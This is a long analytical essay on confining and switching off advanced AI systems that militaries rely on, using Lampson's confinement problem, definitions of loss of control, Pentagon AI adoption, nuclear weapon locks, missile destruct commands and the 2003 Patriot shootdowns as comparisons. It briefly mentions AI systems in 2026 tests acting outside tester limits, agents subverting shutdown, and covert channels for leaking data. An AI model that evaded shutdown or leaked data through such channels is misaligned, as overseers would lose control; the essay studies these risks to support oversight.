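# Confining and Switching Off an Advanced AI System That a Military Depends On

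## What it means to confine an AI system that a military depends on

Confining a program means limiting what it can reach, send out or change to what its operators have authorised. An off switch is any means of stopping a running system from outside it. Engineers have worked on both for ordinary software for decades. They are now military concerns because armed forces use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in planning, intelligence and cyber work. US forces used one, Anthropic's Claude, in the campaign against Iran. In the summer of 2026, AI systems being tested at the companies that build them acted outside the limits their testers had set.

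The operator is the organisation or unit that runs the AI system and gives it tasks, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies the model. A civilian firm can be both, but a military usually buys from a vendor, so the people who understand the model best and the people who rely on it work for different employers. A military depends on a system when stopping it would itself seriously damage the operation, and this dependence makes the system hard to stop. A headquarters can turn off a model on suspicion alone if it only uses the model to edit memos, but it needs a much better reason if it has built its targeting or network defence around it.

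### The file, the running copy and the agent

An AI model in service exists as a file, as one or more running programs, and often as an agent with access to other systems. Disabling one of these can leave the others unchanged.

The file holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It does nothing by itself, but anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Stopping a model at this level means guarding the copies, knowing how many there are, and deleting them. If a vendor deletes the weights from its own data centre, a copy on a military network will still work, and a stolen copy would still work after both of those were deleted.

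A running copy exists once a computer has loaded the model's weights and begun to answer requests. The operator can stop it quickly by ending the program or cutting the power, but anyone who still has the weights and the machine can start the model again. Many users may also share one running copy, so an operator who wants to end a single bad task may have to interrupt the service for everyone else.

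An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps instead of only answering. An ordinary program passes the model's output to a tool (such as a command line, database or email account), returns the result, and prompts the model for the next step. By the time somebody objects, the agent may have altered records, sent messages or started programs on other machines, and those programs keep running after the model stops. To stop an agent properly, the operator has to end the controlling program, withdraw the agent's passwords and access rights, and then find and undo whatever it set in motion. Stopping abruptly can also do harm, because a half-finished change to a network may leave it in a worse state than either the old configuration or the new one.

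### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson gave the classic account of how hard it is to confine a program. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program and must give it data to work on. The program can harm the customer by performing badly or by passing the data to its owner. Wrong outputs are evidence of bad performance, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, so he set that problem aside and asked how to prevent leaks.

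Lampson begins his list of leaks with obvious ones. The program can write the data into a file that its owner reads later, or send it in a message to another program. It can also hide information in the bill for its services, since the owner must receive a copy. In the subtlest leak, the program varies how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, which changes the performance of the whole machine. A second program that watches the performance can recover the data from these changes. Lampson called paths of this sort covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information.

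A confined program cannot leak information if it keeps no memory from one use to the next and calls no other program. Lampson called this rule total isolation, and also "quite impractical", since even a request to the operating system counts as a call. He therefore allowed a confined program to call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The customer, rather than the program, decides what goes into the remaining channels, and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Lampson conceded that enforcement might take substantial resources. A customer who could accept some leakage could instead cap the rate, which would take fewer resources.

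A program that may send nothing to anyone cannot leak, but it is of little use because nobody can read its answer. Lampson's isolated program could reply to its customer but could not call other programs. An AI agent cannot work under that restriction, since calling other programs is what makes it an agent. Under Lampson's relaxed rule, the operator must either trust or confine every tool the agent receives, then make the same choice for each system the tool can reach. A military that connects an agent to its logistics database is making this choice for the database and for everything that reads from it.

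Lampson's problem is narrower than the military one. He worried that a program would leak data to its owner, which today would mean classified material reaching the vendor. He did not consider a program that does damage with access it legitimately holds. He also set aside bad performance, which matters a great deal when the output is advice. A model on a sealed network can still give a planner a wrong assessment through its one approved channel, and the planner can act on it.

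Even a leak has become harder to define. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, describes a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks it which units are likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer summarizes the force's weak points, which no single document did. Lee's company sells security products, but the difficulty is real, because a filter that checks outgoing text against known secrets would have nothing to match the answer with.

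### Three aims, and who holds the means

People who argue about "control" of an AI system often conflate three aims. Containing a system means keeping it within its authorised limits while it works. Correcting it means changing what it does, or reversing what it has done, without taking it out of service, as when an operator refuses an action, removes a tool or restores a record. Disabling it means stopping it altogether. Containment makes the system a little less useful every day, while an off switch has almost no effect on the operation until somebody uses it, and then the operation loses the whole system at once.

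Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give the most concrete advice on containment. They tell operators to ask whether the task needs a given tool, to consider every action the tool would make possible, and to grant only the permissions the task requires. They also want operators to weigh the benefits of lighter human supervision against the risks of wider permissions, and they list military use among the high-stakes settings where this matters.

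To correct or disable an AI system, someone must first notice the problem in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) breaks control into a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and each part can fail on its own. Indicators can lag behind events, decision-makers can freeze, and interventions can come at the wrong moment. An off switch provides only a way to intervene, so it is little use to a unit that learns of the problem a day late or has no officer with the authority to use it.

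The vendor, the operating unit and the government above it might each hold the means to confine the system or switch it off. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can stop it directly. Once the model runs on a network that the vendor cannot reach, the vendor can rely only on whatever behaviour it trained into the model and on its contract, which cannot halt a running program. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In October 2026 the company also told California's governor that it would back a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". The Pentagon has not settled how much access vendors should have to classified networks. MeriTalk's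 *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes a study that research and engineering chief Emil Michael ordered on 27 October of how vendors obtain authorisation, network access and accounts there.

The operating unit is closest to the work. At US Army Cyber Command, soldiers watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may continue without supervision (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still oversaw all of this work. A unit like this will probably be the first to see a fault, but it also has the most to lose from a stop, so giving it sole control of the switch would be awkward.

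A government can withdraw a model from every unit at once. The US government did something similar with Anthropic. Vincent, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), reported a "fast-tracked migration" of classified work to other suppliers. But that was a planned replacement, and an emergency would allow no time for one. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The Pentagon's arrangements support this, since a defence secretary may fully control which vendors the department uses while a unit has lost control of one agent.

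### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix and colleagues collected the published definitions and found that they differ on several points, the most important here being whether people can regain control. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes advanced systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A RAND report on emergency preparedness requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic, so its definition includes cases where people could recover control. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition, covering a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, or subverts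 shutdown mechanisms. Read literally, it would cover an agent that broke a single rule and was stopped by its operator within hours.

If loss of control is permanent by definition, all the effort belongs in prevention, and an incident that someone ended by pulling a plug doesn't count. If people can regain control, they can also plan how to do so in an emergency. Stix and colleagues distinguish degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and may require great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control means permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction. Off switches matter most in the bounded cases, where people can still stop the system but disagree about how much to sacrifice to do so.

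For a military the working definition should include a clock. Loss of control is a situation in which the responsible people can no longer stop or correct an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. A unit that recovers its network a week after the battle did lose control, whatever it managed afterwards. (Older defence documents use the same phrase for other things, among them an adversary seizing a weapon and the loss or theft of information, so a reader who meets it in a Pentagon text should check which is meant.)

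Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This definition is so broad that a failed harvest might count as a loss of control, but it covers a case the other definitions miss. A headquarters that switches off its planning system in the middle of an operation may lose control of the operation even though it still controls the system.

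### How far the Pentagon relies on these models

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its general AI platform for service members, civilian staff and contractors, in December 2025. The platform began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, told a conference in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 had used such tools when the second Trump administration began.

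Other official figures conflict with these. Graham reported a larger number within days of Mazol's speech, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). In June, Michael had claimed that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), three times Mazol's later count of frequent users. Officials evidently define "user" in different ways. Mazol's half million is the most useful number for judging dependence because it separates habitual use from a single visit.

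Personnel have also built agents on the platform. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a count of 100,000 by April, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, put the number at "hundreds of thousands" within six months of the launch. Much of the work is clerical, and losing a drafting assistant would inconvenience an office but not stop its work. But Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where the work is more essential.

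The Army makes large claims for what AI models can do on long tasks and in cyber work. Eubank, whose command uses AI to operate, secure, defend and attack networks, said that an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At Fort Campbell, a team working beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's report of a talk by the team's leader, Capt. Ryan Hetrick. Both men were describing programmes they run, and neither account gives an error rate or identifies who checked the results. If their figures are right, without the Fort Campbell agent the unit would have to find another 85 hours for each run of the task, and people who still knew how to do it by hand. Without an agent, Eubank's analysts would need months more for a task like the one he described.

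Falling back on a different model may not be easy either. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said at the September conference that a shortage of computing capacity would be difficult to overcome. A department short of computing capacity is unlikely to keep a spare model running in case it has to disable the main one. (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Stanley's office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The agencies use the phrase to mean AI in general, not specifically AI that is more intelligent than people.)

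Whether a military could control a system like this therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the operators can keep it confined, given that nearly everything that makes an agent useful is also a connection somebody has to trust. The second is whether they would contain, correct or disable it if that meant losing the use of it in the middle of an operation. Engineers can test the first, at least in part, by attacking their own barriers. The second depends on what commanders and officials do under pressure, and public statements are weak evidence of that. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer as responding to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." He was talking about the pace of development, not a system that had already gone wrong, but a department that thinks of restraint as disarmament may be slow to switch off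 such a system.

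## Locks on nuclear weapons and destruct commands on missiles

American officers and officials have argued since the early 1960s over devices that could stop the country's own nuclear weapons from working. Those weapons were the core of the national defence, so anyone judging such a device had to weigh the risk of an accident or a rogue launch against the risk that a weapon would fail when the president ordered its use. Enough of the record is now public to show how the military reasoned and, in one case, to compare what it did with what a defence secretary believed it had done.

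### The always/never requirement

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a 2020 Department of Defense handbook, sets out the basic requirement that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. In normal handling, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

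Engineers meet these limits partly by including components that break easily. A "weaklink" is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, designed to fail at fairly low levels of heat or shock so that a fire disables the weapon before its protective barriers give way. This serves "never", but it also adds a part that must survive storage, transport and flight for the weapon to work. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to be set off by heat or shock, but it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, and some weapons cannot carry it and still meet their military requirements. The department acknowledges that designers trade safety features against performance and that some warheads lack some of the features.

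The same conflict exists in the chain of command. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call it the always-never dilemma. Political leaders wanted the weapons to be available even after a surprise attack, but they also wanted nobody to fire one without proper authority. President Eisenhower dealt with the first demand by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from him. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held this kind of authority. Feaver and Geers point out that the arrangement cannot work if a coded lock stands between the commander and the weapon. A commander cut off from Washington must already hold everything needed for a valid order. He could then also give an invalid order that nobody below him could distinguish from a valid one.

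Commanders had good reason to fear being cut off. Bruce Blair (2014), a nuclear scholar and former missile launch officer, described declassified studies that the journalist Eric Schlosser had obtained. All of them found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill U.S. leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. To a commander who believed those studies, a lock that needed a code from above meant the Soviets could disarm him by destroying Washington.

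### Kennedy's order and the objections to it

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon or, in some systems, launch it without the right code. A soldier can therefore guard a weapon and load it on an aircraft without being able to use it.

President Kennedy wanted the locks first for Europe, where the United States had given nuclear weapons to its own and allied units. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might fire one. Some diplomats worried about American units too. In commentary reprinted by OpEdNews, the Archive describes a reader of the 1961 defence papers who felt that units in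 the field would use the weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The order and its supporting memorandum are public as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, began the memorandum with four purposes a lock might serve. It might stop one deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, keep American and allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in combat, or, hardest of all, make a weapon useless to people who had seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part, and that nobody could fully meet the last until engineers had built a weapon that destroyed itself when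 someone tried to get around the lock.

Wiesner proposed crude equipment. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if attacked. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry, would get no lock in this first programme because of its size and because units might deploy it so far forward. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would take until August 1964. The summary of the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the government gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963.

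The services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the locks. One worry was that equipment rushed into production would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the devices were simple and that people now generally agreed they would not reduce reliability. He conceded a more serious objection, that a weapon would not work if the combination never arrived from a higher headquarters. He called this "a communication and management problem" and said that, if circumstances demanded, leaders could release the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapons as ready as they had been without locks. This option made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that their protection depended entirely on who had the combinations.

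Other objections were political. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched the locks from public records, thinks the generals misread the motive, since the original concern was with host countries and with bases that an enemy might overrun. In an earlier post, *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) explained that the Pentagon wanted short-range nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where a Soviet-led invasion might capture them within hours or a desperate junior officer might fire one. The locks made this riskier deployment acceptable by reducing the risk of unauthorized use.

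Locks for missiles based in the United States came later. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had seen a feasibility report, according to the summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had personally seen to it that Minuteman missiles had locks. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) reported telling him that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organisation that ran the missiles, had quietly set all the locks to zeros, and that every crew knew it. Crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. According to Blair, the command worried much less about an unauthorised launch than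 about a lock interfering with a wartime order. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him. Blair had been a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, in charge of ten missiles with backup responsibility for 40 more, according to a National Park Service biography.

Bellovin corrected one detail, noting that a permissive action link sits inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier, whereas the Minuteman device controlled only the missile. A thief who removed the warhead would have bypassed the Minuteman device.

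The Air Force denied the story in a document it prepared for Congress in 2014, saying that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman. It also described two separate steps for a launch. A crew first enables the missile, and two launch control centres must then command it to fly. According to a summary of the reply by the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the centres do not store the codes used for that command.

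Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own documents. The Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 shows the enabling panel's eight thumbwheels set to zero, and the text gives zeros as the normal setting. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned one switch. The checklist from that period does not mention an unlock code or include a step for entering one, but the March 1978 version does both. Blair also quoted the command's official history for 1977, which records a plan to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it with the launch order instead.

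The official history is the strongest evidence here because it was not written to settle an argument with Blair. If the command had to remove the code in 1977, crews had held it until then, and the lock would not have stopped them whatever the digits were. Blair's testimony and the missing checklist step together make a good case that the digits stayed at zero during an actual launch sequence. The Air Force's description of the two-step procedure fits the equipment installed in 1977. Blair's complaint was that Congress was told the procedure had applied throughout the 1970s, with no mention of the change.

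Bellovin credits Blair with getting real codes put in. In 2004 Blair mentioned his own letters to the Air Force and an article he had co-written on terrorists seizing missile sites. According to the official history, however, the lock went into real use because it helped the command save money. The command wanted fewer launch crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons. The rule had never been fully reliable, since Bellovin had read that launch officers routinely worked out how to turn two distant keys alone with a spoon and a piece of string. A working lock made up for the loss of the second officer's watch.

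The balance has since moved towards "never", at least in the published rules. The Department of Defense now requires missile, submarine and bomber crews to receive a code from outside before they can launch. The Arms Control Association has published an account of Air Force software safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

### Destruct commands

A lock has no effect once a missile has left the ground. When the military tests a missile, a range safety officer watches the flight and can blow it up by radio if it goes off course. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) mentions that one such officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II, a submarine missile, on its third test. Nuclear-armed missiles have no destruct command. Strategic Air Command refused to add one because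 the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight, according to a passage by Schlosser quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website.

The command's position makes more sense given what is at stake in each case. A test missile is more likely to go wrong than an operational one, and an enemy would gain little by destroying it because only one test vehicle would be lost. An enemy who could destroy operational missiles in flight might stop the country's retaliation, and if he believed he could do this, he would have less reason to fear starting a war.

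Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the objection could be answered. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would try to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Nearly two decades later, the US government had still deployed nothing that could do this. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials and programme managers, but found no official study of the idea. He suspected that an unauthorised launch had been about as likely during the Cold War as an authorised one, yet almost all the money and thought had gone into making authorised launches work.

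In Frankel's system, satellites that already watch for the heat of rocket engines would detect the launch. Whoever has the authority to order a launch would decide whether this one was authorised, since nobody else could know. If it was not, a control centre would send a destruct code by satellite to the missile or to the warheads it had released. The charge would then destroy the weapon in space, and the country under threat would be told where and when to look. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be enough, so he expected the main costs to be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' casings. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper, but the country under threat would still see it coming and might retaliate.

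Frankel considered whether an enemy could trigger the system by guessing the destruct code or by stealing it. The code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which gives about four billion possibilities, and the receiver accepts only a few attempts during the flight. Even with 100 attempts, the chance of hitting the right code is about one in 43 million. Theft is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed changing the codes often, splitting them between sites and storing them in separate groups, so that a spy would have to penetrate several places to get a useful number of them. He admitted that these measures would not eliminate the risk of espionage, and he quoted Bundy, who had told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

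So he added a second code. The destruct receiver would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once leaders had irreversibly decided to launch, they could send a "disable code" that permanently switched the receiver off, making a stolen destruct code useless.

Frankel overstated his case when he concluded that no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason remained for rejecting the idea on national security grounds. His argument about guessing is convincing, but the disable code has to get through, and he suggested that the highest authorities might keep it even after delegating launch authority to commanders. Strategic Air Command worried most about a war in which Washington was destroyed and surviving commanders acted on their own, and in that case there might be nobody left to send the code. The missiles would then fly with their destruct receivers on, against the enemy most likely to have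 stolen the codes. Frankel's system works best in peacetime, when communications are intact and a single missile has been launched by mistake.

He also asked retired submarine commanders. They were adamantly opposed to locks and extremely uncomfortable with destruct commands, mainly because they expected the added complexity to make the weapons less reliable. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct command, because it left a captain free to fire and let somebody else destroy the missile afterwards.

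Being able to call missiles back could also change how readily a president would launch them. Frankel argued that if leaders launched some missiles in response to a warning, this ability would give them about 20 more minutes to check whether the attack was real. He acknowledged that critics could say a president with that option might "play chicken" with nuclear weapons. He thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unlikely, though no president in those years had the option.

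### A worked trade-off

The disagreement between Frankel and Strategic Air Command fits into a short calculation. Let p be the chance, over some period, that a system malfunctions dangerously, and s the chance that the switch then stops it in time. M is the loss if nobody stops the malfunction. On the other side, q is the chance over the same period that an enemy triggers the switch or someone on the same side uses it by mistake, and D is the loss when the system is disabled. The switch is worth fitting when

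p × s × M > q × D

The values below are illustrative, use arbitrary units, and describe no real weapon. In every row p is 0.001, s is 0.9 and M is 1,000, so the expected benefit of the switch is 0.9.

| q | D | Expected benefit (p × s × M) | Expected cost (q × D) | Fit the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |

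Between the first two rows, the chance of hostile or mistaken use rises from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, and the answer changes because the break-even point is 0.018. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented act of sabotage that finely, so two competent people could disagree in good faith about the same switch. Frankel's codes and procedures were meant to push q close to zero. His opponents could accept most of his engineering and still refuse, because they put D near the value of national survival, which makes even a tiny q too high. Bundy's remark goes further, since a president who wants to hear that there is no risk is not weighing q against D at all.

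The third row has the same switch and enemy as the first, but the operation depends twice as heavily on the system, which is enough to reverse the decision. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of the switch, because stopping a real malfunction also means losing the use of the system. The saving is therefore M minus D, which lowers the benefit in the first row from 0.9 to 0.855. The correction grows with dependence. If losing the system did as much damage as the malfunction, stopping the malfunction would save nothing.

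The value of s depends on people as well as engineering. Before 1977, the lock meant to stop rogue Minuteman crews had an s of roughly zero because the crews had the code. McNamara presumably assumed a value close to one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A warhead does not copy itself, so a crew that disables one does not have to look for copies, as the operator of an AI model might. A warhead also does nothing on its own, so its lock only has to keep it inactive, and the weapon stays safe if the unlock code never arrives. An AI agent is already running when a problem starts, so the operator has to get a stop command to it, and the agent keeps running if that command is lost.

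That makes an agent more like Frankel's missile in flight, though a ballistic missile cannot change its behaviour to avoid the destruct signal. For a missile, s depends on the equipment and the people who use it, but for an AI agent it may also depend on the agent's own behaviour, which designers of AI off switches have to address.

A nuclear weapon can sit unused for decades, so disabling one by mistake in peacetime may do little immediate harm if somebody repairs it before a war, but planners who use an AI model every day would miss it within hours. A military that buys its models may also fear that the vendor, and not only an enemy, could misuse the switch to disable them.

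## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the rules on switching autonomous systems off

Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard them. The Patriot is a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and it can run with very little human help. Coalition forces depended on it because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at them. Commanders restricted the Patriot after the first shootdown, and the second happened while that restriction was in force. The Pentagon issued its written rules on stopping autonomous weapons nine years later, and they leave out much of what a general-purpose AI model does for a headquarters.

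### How a Patriot battery comes to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a crew, and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. Its software classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and by whether it answers an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

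John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where misidentifying a target is much more likely, and the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because people cannot handle each step of a ballistic missile engagement in the time available. By Hawley's account, the Army came out of the war trusting the mode far too much. He warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

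The 1991 war also included an early case of a crew keeping a Patriot switched on for longer than its developers expected. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes the Scud strike that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery failed to intercept the missile because its tracking had lost precision after running for so long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they did not think crews would run the computer for that long without restarting it, though a crew that expects missiles at any hour has an obvious reason to keep it running.

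### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's account.

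The board of inquiry found several contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were meant to cover missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken IFF. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had to contact their battalion through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.

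The crew could have held its fire, and the board thought the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that this crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and its investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, but it also means a crew could follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

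Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. No one was hurt. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

### Launchers on standby

Hawley describes what commanders did after a Patriot shot down the Tornado. He has a stake in the story because he had predicted this kind of accident and later led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, but he also had unusual access to the people who investigated the shootdown.

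Commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode and kept tracking and classifying, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. The restriction must have seemed to sacrifice little, since they kept the radar and the software and added only one human step.

On 2 April, US Navy pilot Lt. Nathan White was flying his F/A-18C back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Patriot system falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that resembled a missile's path.

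The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system had already classified something as a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or, Hawley suggests, forgot under pressure. The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, and its seeker found White's aircraft instead.

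The restriction therefore failed at the first sign of the threat that made Patriot necessary. A launcher on standby cannot stop a ballistic missile, so any report of one was bound to bring the launchers back to ready. The director did not think he was giving up the second look. But in automatic mode, the setting that readied the launchers also permitted them to fire, so he could not do one without the other. A separate control for consent to fire would have let him ready the launchers and then wait.

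An Army board found that the director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had hit an F-18. An abort in flight depends on someone recognising the evidence within seconds, even if the board is right that it existed somewhere in the headquarters.

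The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could engage only when Air Force controllers specifically approved, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. In Hawley's view, this took Patriot out of the fight. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, credited Patriot with engaging all nine missiles that had threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable. So the military in effect switched off a system it depended on, but only after a milder restriction had failed and three people had died. The decision did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but nobody could have known that when the Air Force made it.

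### What the override was worth

The Board's review blamed IFF equipment that had already performed badly in training exercises, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and an operating protocol that was "largely automatic". Its figures help to explain why automatic firing suited Iraq so badly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. An error rate that looks excellent in a test can be intolerable in a crowded sky. (Accounts count the engagements differently. The nine missiles and the two shootdowns make Hawley's total of eleven, and *Machine Failing* gets twelve, apparently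 by including the F-16.)

The Board wanted more operator involvement and control. *Machine Failing* doubts that this would have helped much, because even experienced operators would have had very little time to overrule the system and very little information to go on. It puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought Patriot. Contractors took feedback from soldiers only when the design was nearly finished and too expensive to change, then left the crews to cope with the remaining faults.

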